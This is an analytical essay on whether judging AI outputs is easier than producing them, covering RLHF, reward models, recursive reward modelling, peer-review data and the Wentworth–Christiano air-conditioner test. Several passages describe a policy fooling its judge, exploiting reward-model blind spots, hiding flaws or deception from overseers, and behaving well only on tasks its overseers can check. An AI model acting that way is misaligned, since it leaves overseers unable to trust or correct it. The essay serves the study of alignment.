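# Whether judging outcomes is easier than producing them, and whether that keeps AI alignment level with capability

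## The argument and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of today's practice relies on feedback. A system produces an answer or takes an action, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The quality of the scores limits how well this method works, so the question is whether scoring can stay good enough to steer AI systems as they become more capable.

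In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) expected future superhuman models to behave in ways too complex for people to evaluate reliably. A common reply to this worry is that judging work is easier than producing it. Plenty of people who could never build a smartphone can tell a good one from a bad one. If the same holds for the work of AI systems, an evaluator can steer a system more capable than itself. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior".

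### One round of training on human feedback

Researchers call the model under training the policy. Formally, a policy maps the history so far to a set of probabilities over the next action. For a chatbot, the history is the conversation and the actions are the pieces of text it writes. The judge scores the policy's output. It can be a person, another language model, or a reward model, which developers train on human preferences and then use in a person's place.

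The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). We can follow the method through with a single prompt, "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue".

1. A contractor writes a good answer. Together with demonstrations for thousands of other prompts (about 13,000 in all), it serves as training data for a first policy, which learns to answer questions in roughly the right manner.
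2. The policy writes several answers of its own and a contractor ranks them. Answer A explains that sunlight mixes many colours and that air scatters the blue the most. Answer B explains that the sky reflects the sea. The contractor puts A above B, and the reward model learns from this ranking and many like it.
3. The contractors step back. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

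Developers can then repeat the second and third steps, collecting new rankings of the improved policy's answers.

The reward model itself is a modest piece of machinery. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the usual design: a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score r. The chance that a person prefers A to B is then modelled as

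P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that the contractor chooses A is about 82%. Because the contractor chose A, training widens the gap between the two scores; it would have narrowed the gap if the contractor had chosen B. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

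A reward model lets a limited amount of human judgement cover a lot of training. Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, wrote that InstructGPT needed about 50,000 human comparisons for about 300,000 episodes of training. The other episodes train the policy on the reward model's prediction of what a person would have preferred.

The first step requires more of people than the other two, because a contractor has to be able to do the task to write a demonstration, but only has to recognise the better answer to rank answers. Leike and Krueger's group emphasised this difference. A policy that copies demonstrations will seldom do much better than the demonstrator, whereas one that learns from scored outcomes has to discover which actions lead to a good score, and may find some that no teacher would have thought of. Their example of the creativity they wanted was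 Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game.

RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, and the judge is often another AI. Lambert describes language models that compare two answers against a written principle ("Is the answer truthful?") or grade an answer against a checklist written for that prompt. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result. Whether the judge is a person, an AI or a program, it scores answers that the model being trained has produced. By Lambert's rule of thumb, human preferences are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI preferences are consistent but biased in ways that can have unintended effects on the model being trained.

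### Sudoku, NP and certificates

The belief that judging outcomes is easier than producing them gets some of its credibility from theoretical computer science. Sudoku illustrates the idea. Filling in a standard nine-by-nine grid can take a person an evening, but checking a completed one takes a couple of minutes. The checker only has to confirm that the grid keeps the printed clues and that each row, column and box contains every digit once. A computer solves a puzzle of this size in a fraction of a second, so the gap becomes serious only on larger grids. The work of checking grows slowly with the number of cells, while the work of solving grows far faster with every known method.

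Whether a Sudoku grid has a solution is a yes-or-no question. If the answer is "yes", a completed grid is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm the answer quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers all have such certificates, where "quickly" means that checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The definition doesn't require certificates for "no" answers, and nobody knows a type of short certificate that works for every Sudoku with no solution.

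P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, was still open in early December 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered proofs of a related conjecture. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (2026) put the probability of that answer at 96%. His figure had been 97% until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow solving has to be. So the gap between checking and solving is probably real, but it may be narrower than many people had assumed.

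Leike and colleagues explicitly drew the parallel with training. If φ(x) means "behaviour x passes the judge's check", then training a policy is like proving that some x with φ(x) exists: the policy supplies x, and the judge only has to evaluate φ(x). They took the common belief that P and NP differ as support for their assumption. It does offer some support, but only by analogy. A proof that P and NP differ would show that some problems are hard to solve in their worst cases, but not that any particular task people give to an AI is among them. The comparison also presupposes a check φ that a judge can carry out quickly and correctly.

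### The argument as a chain of premises

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Judging whether an output is acceptable is easier than producing an acceptable output.
2. The judge's signal shapes the policy, because training makes behaviour that scores well more common.
3. So a judge can supervise a policy as able as itself, or somewhat abler.
4. So alignment keeps pace with capability.

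Lambert calls the first premise a core intuition behind preference data: people and AI models find it "far easier" to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The premise has exceptions, and Leike and colleagues named one themselves. Judging whether "yes" is the right answer to a yes-or-no question is the same task as answering it. They proposed asking for an explanation as well, since an explanation is typically easier to assess than to come up with. They also limited their version of the premise to "many tasks", but the conclusion in line 4 depends on it holding for the tasks on which a misaligned system could do serious harm.

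InstructGPT is decent evidence for the second premise. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training signal clearly changed the policy a lot, but that doesn't guarantee that training will produce the intended behavior. Leike and Krueger's group warned that even with a correct reward function, training may stall or explore too little, leaving a policy that does something other than what the function rewards. They called this the "reward-result gap".

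The step from line 3 to line 4 is easy to miss. The evaluation advantage is the degree to which judging is easier than producing, at equal ability or equal effort. If ability is a single scale and a judge at level 10 can reliably assess work up to level 12, that judge can supervise a policy at level 11 but not one at level 15. If the judge stays at level 10, the evaluation advantage only extends supervision to level 12, and a policy that keeps improving will pass that level.

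So the judge has to improve too. Leike and colleagues proposed having each generation of AI help people judge the next. Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. An earlier system summarises the plot, checks the grammar and assesses the characters, and a person uses this help to score the book. Each of those jobs is simpler than writing a novel, so a weaker system can learn it first. If every generation is aligned and helps well enough, the next should be aligned as well, much as in a proof by induction. They left open whether small errors in one generation grow into larger ones in the next, and line 4 depends heavily on the answer.

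### Three meanings of "easier"

People who argue about the first premise often mean different things by "easier". Leike and Krueger's group said the word could refer to labour, effort or the number of insights required, or to the formal notions of complexity theory. For alignment, it helps to separate three meanings.

Judging work can take less effort than producing it. Leike estimates that reviewers spend perhaps 12 hours in total on a conference paper that took its authors more than 1,000. This difference matters a lot to anyone paying for feedback, but a quick judgment can still be wrong.

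Judging can also be more accurate than producing, meaning that the same person or model recognises good work more reliably than it produces it. The post *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* discusses a scheme that relies on this, in which one copy of a model oversees another in the hope that "verification is generally easier than generation". Line 3 of the argument requires at least this advantage. The advantage is hard to measure because a judge who picks between two answers at random is right half the time, while a writer who guesses at random produces almost nothing of value.

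Under the last and most demanding meaning, judging stays reliable even when training pushes the policy toward answers the judge will accept. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred. If the policy writes one bad answer, it has a 1% chance of being accepted. If the policy writes a hundred different bad answers and submits the one the judge scores highest, the chance that a bad answer is accepted rises to about 63%, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent. Reinforcement learning searches much more thoroughly than this, and it does so against the same judge throughout training. Leike, who defends the first premise, concedes that outputs built to fool a judge may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones.

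Sudoku is easy to judge in all three senses. Checking a grid takes little work, a poor solver can do it without error, and no solver, however cunning, can produce a wrong grid that passes a careful check. The example can therefore make judging in general look easier than it is. Showing that an essay takes less time to judge than to write establishes only the first sense.

### Two versions of the argument

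The argument also comes in two versions, which differ in where the judge sits.

In one version of the argument, the judge is an overseer outside the policy, either a person or a person with AI help, who has to tell whether the policy's work is acceptable. Leike, for example, claims that as long as judging is easier than producing, people with AI help can stay ahead of a system about as smart as they are. Alignment would then keep pace with capability because people could keep providing a good training signal.

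In the other version of the argument, the AI itself does the judging. A language model picks up a sense of human values early and fairly easily by reading an enormous amount of human writing about what is good, bad, kind or cruel. The layer that turns a language model into a reward model is small, which hints that the language model has already learned most of what the reward model needs. On this account, alignment keeps pace with capability because the AI's learned sense of good and bad carries over to new situations at least as well as its skill at getting things done.

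The two versions can fail separately. An overseer may approve a plan that the AI itself would have recognised as flawed, and the AI's own sense of good and bad does not help unless something makes the AI act on it or report it. A model may also give excellent answers to moral questions but choose its actions on some other basis, and alignment then depends on whether the overseers notice. Evidence that language models understand human values therefore supports the second version more directly than the first. It covers only half of what the second version needs, because that understanding must also govern what the AI does.

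Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, defends the opposing thesis that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He argues that at some point an AI's skills will carry over to domains far outside its training without the good behaviour it learned in training. On this view, a system could satisfy its judges throughout training and still go badly wrong afterwards.

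## The case that easier judging lets alignment keep up

The rival prediction to Soares's is that an AI's judgement will carry over to new situations at least as well as its skills do. Some support for it comes from chatbot training. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, wanted to train a chatbot on fresh feedback but could not afford to pay people for it, so they trained a reward model on public datasets of human preferences to judge the chatbot's new answers. Other groups had already found that this improves a chatbot, which is a little puzzling because no person has judged the new answers. To explain this, Dong and colleagues conjectured that "the reward model (discriminator) usually generalizes better than the policy (generator)".

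A policy and a reward model can both be trained directly on the same human comparisons. In practice, the policy improves further when the reward model scores answers from outside that dataset, so the reward model has apparently learned something from the comparisons that the policy missed. Dong and colleagues offered this explanation in passing, as a guess, and did not test it. Part of the gain may instead come from correcting the policy on answers it writes itself, rather than on answers other models wrote.

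### Reasons to expect judgement to carry over

Those who take the conjecture seriously point first to how little effort developers put into reward models. Dong and colleagues built theirs in the usual way, from a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and the scoring layer they added has only about four thousand parameters. They also describe a preference model with just 0.4 billion parameters whose judgements helped train a much larger Mistral model. The Mistral model won 26.4% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a model's answers with those of a strong reference model.

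The tiny layer is weaker evidence than it looks because the judge also includes the model's other eight billion parameters. The layer's score depends on what those parameters have learned, and Dong and colleagues trained them further too. The 0.4-billion-parameter model is better evidence because the whole judge is small, although another AI judge measured its success.

Complexity theory supplies another reason. For a yes-or-no problem, checking is never harder than solving, because a checker who can solve the problem can ignore the certificate and solve it directly. Like the belief that P and NP differ, this supports a claim about good and bad outcomes only by analogy.

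Everyday life also seems to suggest that judging is easier than producing. People seldom mistake a bad situation for a good one; more often they don't know what they want, or can't bring it about. Far more people criticise films, governments and football teams than could make a film, run a country or win a match, but this mostly shows that criticising takes little effort, whether or not the critic is right. A football crowd can see that its team has lost and still be wrong about which substitution would have saved the match.

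Some who hold this view add that values are simple to learn and that children know what they want long before they can get it. They also think an AI can act cautiously by treating outcomes as bad when it is unsure of their value.

They attach an important caveat, however. A reward model can generalise well and still have blind spots, and a policy trained directly against it may find them. The danger is greatest when the policy is much more powerful than the reward model and nothing keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. Developers usually add a penalty for that purpose. In the version that Dong and colleagues describe, training aims to maximise

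average score − η × (divergence of the policy from its starting point),

where the divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved and η sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/η) and then rescales, so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reward model overrates a bad answer by one point, the odds of that answer against a correctly scored one rise by a factor of e^(1/η). That is about 2.7 when η is 1, and about 22,000 when η is 0.1. With a weak penalty, then, a small error of judgement can dominate what the policy does. The caveat also sits awkwardly with the evidence from small reward models: a judge much smaller than the policy suggests that judging is easy, but it is also the kind of judge that a policy is most likely to outwit.

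### Leike's survey of human work

Leike was head of alignment at OpenAI when he wrote *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, and he argued mainly from the ways people already judge each other's work. He starts with formal problems like those in NP, then turns to games. Spectators can tell who is winning and who is playing well, although few of them could play at that level. Leike reasons that nobody would watch if they couldn't tell.

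Popular games are easy to judge because people watch the games they can follow. This makes them a biased sample of tasks, and tasks that weren't chosen for this reason may not be as easy to judge.

The argument from jobs is harder to dismiss, because companies need work done whether or not it is easy to assess. No company can spend as many hours evaluating an employee as the employee spends working. If brief evaluations contained no information, promotions and dismissals would be more or less random, and companies that skipped evaluations would save money and outcompete the rest. Leike's argument shows that brief evaluations are better than none, but it doesn't show how much better, and he doesn't claim that they are perfect.

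Leike notes that buyers can compare smartphones quite well, even on fuzzy qualities such as how nice a phone is to hold. But they can't compare nutritional supplements, because finding out what is in a pill takes expensive laboratory equipment, so poor products often flood the market. This is a warning for AI, because producers have little reason to supply the property that matters when judges can't observe it.

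He also lists tasks for which the principle is generally false. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a given squiggle is yours. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard.

In most of the favourable examples, the judge can see how the finished thing performs, for example by checking the final score of a match or using a phone. Leike asks whether reviewing code would still be easier than writing it if the reviewer were not allowed to run it, a restriction that might be prudent if the code could contain an attack. He thinks rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier.

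### What agreement between reviewers shows

Academic research is the domain closest to the work Leike wants AI systems to do, and the only one for which he gives figures. He estimates that a paper at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review. Two independent NeurIPS committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which Leike considers remarkable given how much less effort goes into reviewing than writing.

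The figure comes from an experiment that Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran as chairs of the 2021 conference and reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They secretly sent 10% of submissions to two committees, neither of which knew about the other. These were the results for the 882 papers still under consideration when the first reviews came out:

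| Outcome | Papers | Share | Share if committees had chosen at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both committees accepted | 99 | 11% | 5% |
| Only one committee accepted | 203 | 23% | 35% |
| Neither committee accepted | 580 | 66% | 60% |

Most of the agreement is on the 580 papers that neither committee accepted. Because committees reject most submissions, two committees choosing at random would agree on 65% of papers. The real committees' agreement was about a third of the way from 65% to 100%. Even that slightly overstates their agreement, because the 580 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing early reviews. Without those, agreement falls to 73%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half.

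Leike also cites 94% agreement on which papers the committees picked out for talks and other special attention. One committee picked 29 papers and the other 25, and only three were on both lists. Chance matters even more here, because both committees left out nearly every paper. Two committees would also agree on about 94% of all submissions if each picked 3% at random. Leike compares the NeurIPS figures favourably with the 70–80% agreement between OpenAI's contractors, but contractors choosing between two answers would agree half the time by chance, so relative to chance they did better than the committees.

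Even perfect agreement would not show that the committees were right. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reanalysed a similar experiment that they had run at the 2014 conference. They point out that two committees that simply counted references would make consistent but bad decisions. Disagreement does reveal errors if every paper deserves a definite verdict. In that case, one committee was wrong about each of the 203 split papers, so the committees' average error rate was at least 11.5%. Many of those papers were borderline and perhaps had no right verdict. But Beygelzimer and colleagues found that some splits occurred because one committee noticed a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed. When both committees miss such a problem, the paper counts as an agreement.

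Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with the citations papers received over the following seven years. Higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers, but scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This is mildly encouraging for AI oversight, where the priority is to keep bad work out. However, citations measure influence rather than truth, and a flawed paper can be influential.

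The NeurIPS results support Leike on effort, because 12 hours of judging do extract real information about 1,000 hours of work. They are much weaker evidence that the judgements are accurate. The reviewers were also judging papers by people who were mostly trying to do good research, not the output of a system trained over many thousands of attempts to get past those same reviewers.

### Confirming a flaw that someone else has found

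Reviewers who miss an error can often recognise it at once when a colleague points to it. Many defenders of the evaluation advantage rely mainly on this fact. Leike explained it to Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, with the example of code: checking that a suggested bug is real is much easier than finding all the bugs. Someone hiding a flaw can concentrate on one spot while the reviewer has to search everywhere, but a correct report of where the flaw is removes that advantage.

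The Underhanded C Contest, in which contestants write innocent-looking programs that do something malicious, is an informal test of the argument. Defenders say that in the entries they have looked at, even laypeople can recognise the trick fairly quickly when someone points it out. They would change their minds if they saw a software vulnerability that was still hard to confirm after a correct explanation.

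This version of the argument is about delegation, so it demands less of the judge than the original premise might suggest. A client who can't tell whether a program is safe can send it back and ask for one that is easier to understand. Leike gives a similar example in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Suppose an AI writes code that works only if a certain large number is prime, and the AI has a reliable hunch that it is but no evidence. An assistant points out that the evidence is missing, and the human overseers reject the code. They may lose some good work this way, and Leike accepts that the loss could be substantial.

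The judge also does not have to catch every flaw. Suppose the policy gains one point for each hidden flaw the judge misses and loses ten for each one the judge finds. Hiding flaws then loses points on average if the judge catches more than one in eleven. This reasoning suits training, where the policy makes many attempts and no single one does much damage. It is much less reassuring for an action that could be catastrophic the first time.

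Judging can be easier than producing even when the judge misses a flaw. Someone who buys a refrigerator with a hidden defect has judged it badly, but would have had much more trouble building a better one.

A person can confirm each bug that an assistant reports, and so filter out false alarms. But if the assistant reports no bugs, the person has nothing to confirm. The code may be clean, or the assistant may have missed a bug or withheld one it found.

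### Using one model to judge the next

If assistants can make people better judges, the judge no longer has to stand still while the policy improves. The method that Leike has in mind is recursive reward modelling, the scheme behind the earlier example of the fantasy novel. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a workshop talk, divided tasks into levels. People can reliably judge a level-one task without help. They can judge a level-two task with an assistant trained on level-one tasks, and a level-three task with an assistant trained on level-two tasks. For software, the process might run like this:

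1. Developers train a bug-finder with ordinary RLHF. It reports a suspicious line and an input that makes the program fail, and a person checks the report and scores it.
2. Another model writes a whole codebase, which is too large for a person to review alone. The person scores it with the bug-finder's help, and those scores train the model that writes the code.
3. The newly trained model helps people judge something harder. Proving that a subtle bug exists may require a complicated test program, for example, and people then need help to check the test program as well.

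Leike became more optimistic about the scheme because early experiments showed that AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws. But he told the workshop that knowing when to trust the assistant was a core unsolved problem, because above the first level the assistant does work that people can't check directly. The model may also be better than its overseers at identifying which level a task belongs to. It could then behave well on every task they can judge and badly on one slightly too hard for them to judge.

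Leike sees the same structure in human institutions, where managers have to judge experts in fields they don't understand. He guesses that the quality of judgement falls at the higher levels, and gives economic policy as an example of something people may have no good way to evaluate. If AI-assisted judges follow that pattern, each additional level makes the scheme less dependable.

### Why the chain may only need a few links

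Leike does not expect recursive reward modelling to scale indefinitely, but he argues that it only has to produce what he calls a minimal viable product, an AI that can do useful alignment research and look for better methods. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he says that a roughly human-level AI researcher would probably start by working out how to align the next version of itself, rather than vastly smarter systems. That next version could then apply more intelligence to the problem. In 2023 he put the chance that some version of this plan would eventually succeed at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier.

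He thinks such a researcher would be easier to align than a general-purpose agent, partly because it can work on small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after reading a paper, so nobody has to train it to pursue goals over months or years. It also doesn't need an internet connection. And because it doesn't compete for customers, its developers can accept supervision that would be too slow and expensive for a commercial product. Its output needs unusually close scrutiny, though, because a misaligned system could gain power through research on how to build the next generation of AI.

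The case then depends on whether people, with or without AI help, can recognise good alignment research. Leike thinks they can. He argues that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution independently. That would be bad, but it is no reason to think that alignment research is easier to judge. Leike also writes in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any piece of conceptual work counts as real progress, which gives some reason to doubt that they can recognise good research.

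## The case that judging is not easier where it matters

Most of Leike's favourable examples involve work that people already pay others to do. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks this is why judging looks easy in those examples. People tend to delegate a job when they can tell a good result from a bad one, so many delegated jobs are easy to judge. Jobs that are hard to judge are also hard to sell, and few people notice that they are missing from such examples.

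Wentworth makes a similar criticism of the argument from complexity theory. The intuition that checking is easier than solving comes mostly from problems in NP, and a problem is in NP only if its "yes" answers are easy to check. The intuition is therefore weak evidence about problems whose answers are hard to check, and making a powerful AI safe may be one of them.

### Programs that halt

Wentworth uses the halting problem to show that producing can be easier than judging. The problem is to decide whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one line that prints "hello", but no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it halts. Suppose some program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of H's answer, looping forever if the answer is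 "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

This is compatible with the earlier point that checking a yes-or-no problem is never harder than solving it, because there the solver and the checker face the same question. In Wentworth's example, the writer chooses which program to submit and can pick an easy one, while the judge has to assess whatever they receive. The same asymmetry can arise with large numbers. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but someone who receives only the product has no known quick way to tell, on an ordinary computer, that it has just two prime factors. If the sender also supplies the primes, the check becomes easy.

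Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, replied that the judge doesn't have to accept whatever arrives. He compared the example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Confirming that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough would take very precise instruments, but the client can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone might submit a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. A judge who can't tell whether it halts can reject it and ask for another. A very strict judge could accept only programs that have no loops and never call themselves, all of which halt. That judge would reject most useful software but never accept a program that runs forever.

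Wentworth answered that sending work back deals with borderline cases but not with an adversary, who will look for programs that seem obviously fine but aren't. The judge has no reason to send those back. Honest authors also sometimes produce work that looks right but isn't. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the mistake.

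This answer doesn't defeat the strict judge, since nobody can hide a loop in a program that has none. But that judge relies on a rule that guarantees the desired property. Nobody has a comparable rule for whether an AI's plan is safe, so a person judging the plan has to rely partly on what seems obvious, and an adversary can exploit that.

The two also disagree about everyday work. Christiano's intuition comes from tasks such as reviewing papers and catching fraud, which often take far less effort than writing papers or committing fraud. Wentworth thinks these tasks look easy because nobody expects reviewers or auditors to catch everything. He argued that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write one either if making an error carried the same penalty. He thinks a meaningful chance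 of catching a cheat is enough for delegation, though that holds only where people can survive failing to catch one.

Christiano's other defence, that people can easily confirm a flaw once someone points it out, led to a dispute about evidence. Wentworth argued that even if there were many flaws people couldn't confirm this way, they would mostly fail to notice these exceptions, because recognising one means confirming the flaw. He thought the unreliability of jury trials suggests that ordinary people often can't follow a lawyer who has found a real hole in the other side's case, although juries could also go wrong because of prejudice or bad lawyers. Christiano suggested looking at areas where the truth eventually comes out. For example, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by breaking into the system, even if no reviewer understood the explanation. So the question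 can be tested, but neither of them offered systematic data.

### Flaws that clients don't know to look for

Leike accepts that judging is sometimes harder than producing, as with encryption, but says what matters is whether this is true of the things we are interested in. Wentworth thinks it is true of a great many things, including most of the objects in his house. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he predicted that if he picked one at random and researched it in depth, it would usually turn out to be bad in some way that he hadn't noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. His typical example is desks and chairs. People bend their necks to see a badly placed screen without noticing, the pain comes much later, and they may not connect it with the desk.

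He thinks much of the difficulty in expert work is knowing what to ask and what to pay attention to, and a client without the expertise doesn't know these things. Someone who commissions an app can see whether it runs, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could modify it.

Sometimes even the final outcome is little evidence of who did good work. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers who each make one part of an expensive one-off product, which fails if any part is faulty. When the product fails, the worker who made the backup yellow connector can't tell whether that part caused the failure. If each part independently works 99% of the time, the product fails about 63% of the time, but learning that it failed raises the chance that any particular part was faulty only from 1% to about 1.6%.

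Some readers accused Wentworth of concluding that all the important properties are hard to verify just because some properties are. He replied that he doesn't need the stronger claim, because a single hard-to-verify property is enough to stop people from delegating a system's alignment if their survival depends on the system having that property. His candidates include strategic deception, whether the system builds another AI, and whether its notions of "human" and "dead" extend to new cases as ours do.

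Suppose a safe system needs ten properties. Judges can confirm nine of them with certainty but can't assess the tenth, which half of the candidate systems lack. Half of the systems they approve will then be unsafe. Wentworth adds that clients can usually delegate the properties they can check, so the remaining difficulty tends to lie in the ones they can't.

One commenter objected that strategic deception is a large family of behaviours, some of which people can detect. By catching the simpler forms, developers could learn something about how often a training method produces deceptive systems, and could stop using the method until they understood it better. Partial checks can therefore reduce the risk, which is a good reason to doubt that one hard-to-judge property blocks delegation completely. This argument depends on developers being willing to stop, and on the deception they catch resembling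 the deception they miss.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought that Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim. Wentworth had argued that verification isn't easy, but Shah and Christiano hold that it is easier than generation. Shah doesn't much care if he misses flaws in a refrigerator, unless building a better one from scratch would have been easier than noticing them.

Shah is right about the comparison, but Wentworth's argument about a single property can hold even if evaluation is easier than production. Detecting deception could be easier than building an honest AI and still be too hard for the people who have to do it. Shah's reply therefore defends the first premise of the original argument but leaves open whether an evaluation advantage is large enough for safe supervision.

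Shah's case for delegation doesn't rely much on the premise that judging work is easier than producing it. Suppose AIs twice as smart as people already exist, and someone has to align AIs four times as smart. If the existing AIs are misaligned, further research by humans alone probably won't change much, so people lose little by delegating the work to them. If they are aligned, their help should improve the odds. Shah takes the pace of AI progress as given in this argument, but agrees that the difficulty of verification matters to whether people should try to slow that progress.

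The two sides disagree less than some of their language suggests. Wentworth gives "approximately-zero probability" to the view that verification is generally easy, which he attributes to Christiano, but he thinks there is a significant chance of successfully delegating most alignment work. Another commenter doubted that Christiano holds that view, since Christiano thinks hiring is difficult because it is hard to verify that someone is good at their job.

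### The air conditioner test

Wentworth and Christiano used a portable air conditioner to test one of their disagreements. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, Wentworth had argued that a model averaging 4.7 out of 5 stars on Amazon had a major flaw because it had only one hose. The machine draws in air from the room, cools some of it, and uses the rest to carry heat out of the window. Warm air from outside then leaks in to replace the air that leaves.

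A second hose solves this by bringing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. Wentworth put the cost of adding one at no more than $20, on a machine that sells for $300–500. He argued that buyers feel the cool air and don't blame the machine for the warm air leaking in elsewhere. He bought a one-hose unit in 2019 and didn't know they existed until he opened the box.

Several readers thought that he was exaggerating the flaw. Christiano estimated that a one-hose unit would be 25–30% less efficient when cooling from 90°F to 80°F. His rough formula for the share of cooling lost was

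(outdoor temperature − indoor temperature) / (exhaust temperature − indoor temperature).

The denominator is proportional to the heat that each unit of exhaust air carries out, and the numerator is proportional to the heat that the replacement air brings back in. With exhaust at 130°F, the formula gives 10/50, or 20%. Christiano acknowledged that his guess for the exhaust temperature might have been too high.

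Official efficiency ratings and tests by Wirecutter, a product-review site, also suggested that the second hose made only a modest difference. But Wentworth found that the ratings gave 80% of their weight to conditions in which it was only 3°F warmer outside than inside, and that Wirecutter had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine. Anyone relying on these expert judges would have had to know how they ran their tests to notice these limitations.

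Wentworth described his test in advance in *Preregistration* (johnswentworth, 2022). He would run his air conditioner with and without a homemade cardboard second hose, wait for the temperature to settle, and measure how much cooler the room was than the air outside. He was about 90% confident that this gap would be at least 50% larger with two hoses, and his median guess was double. Christiano's estimate implied a gap 33–43% larger. Wentworth acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the example, so a correct prediction would be weak evidence for his general view, but a wrong one would count against it.

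Both predictions turned out to be too high, as Wentworth reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*:

| Fan setting | Gap with one hose | Gap with two hoses | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |

A control run helped explain why. With the air conditioner off, the room was still 13.1°F cooler than outside after an hour. Either the room warmed very slowly or cooler neighbouring rooms were affecting its temperature, which Wentworth thought was more important. Much of the gap he had chosen to measure therefore had little to do with the air conditioner.

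Wentworth then reanalysed the high-fan results, using the room's temperature in the control run as the baseline. On this measure, the unit cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, close to the factor of two he had guessed. When he put the measured temperatures into Christiano's formula, it also predicted an improvement of 75–180%, mainly because the one-hose exhaust was only 98–100°F.

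Wentworth hadn't preregistered this analysis, and he warned readers to be suspicious of it. The result is sensitive to the baseline. It was 82°F outside during the control run, compared with 85–88°F for most of the testing, so the room without air conditioning might have been warmer during the other runs. If we instead subtract the control gap of 13.1°F from the gaps in the table, the second hose improves cooling by 63% on high fan and 28% on low. I therefore trust the direction of the correction more than the factor of two.

 

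Wentworth concluded that buyers do overlook large flaws that would be cheap to fix, and that such products can't be very rare if he was able to find one. He also concluded from his failed prediction that the metric people choose won't measure what they wanted it to, especially on the first try. That failure may be better evidence for his side than the hoses are, because he knew what he wanted to find out, published his plan and answered readers' criticisms of it, and still measured the wrong thing.

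Wentworth's critics could point out that the one-hose unit had cooled the room to about 66°F, which many people would find comfortable. Shops also sell two-hose units, and some buyers may reasonably prefer a cheaper or simpler machine. One critic was annoyed that Wentworth had kept his conclusion after the preregistered test went against him. Wentworth was slightly worried that he was avoiding evidence against his view.

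The episode doesn't weaken Shah's comparison much, because finding the flaw took some cardboard and thermometers, far less than designing an air conditioner takes. Shah wrote that neither he nor Christiano thought the episode had much bearing on alignment. A single cherry-picked product also can't show how common such flaws are. Sam Marks, commenting on *Preregistration*, suggested that a more thorough test would check many top-rated products for serious side effects that their buyers had missed.

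### Plans people can't vet and errors raters share

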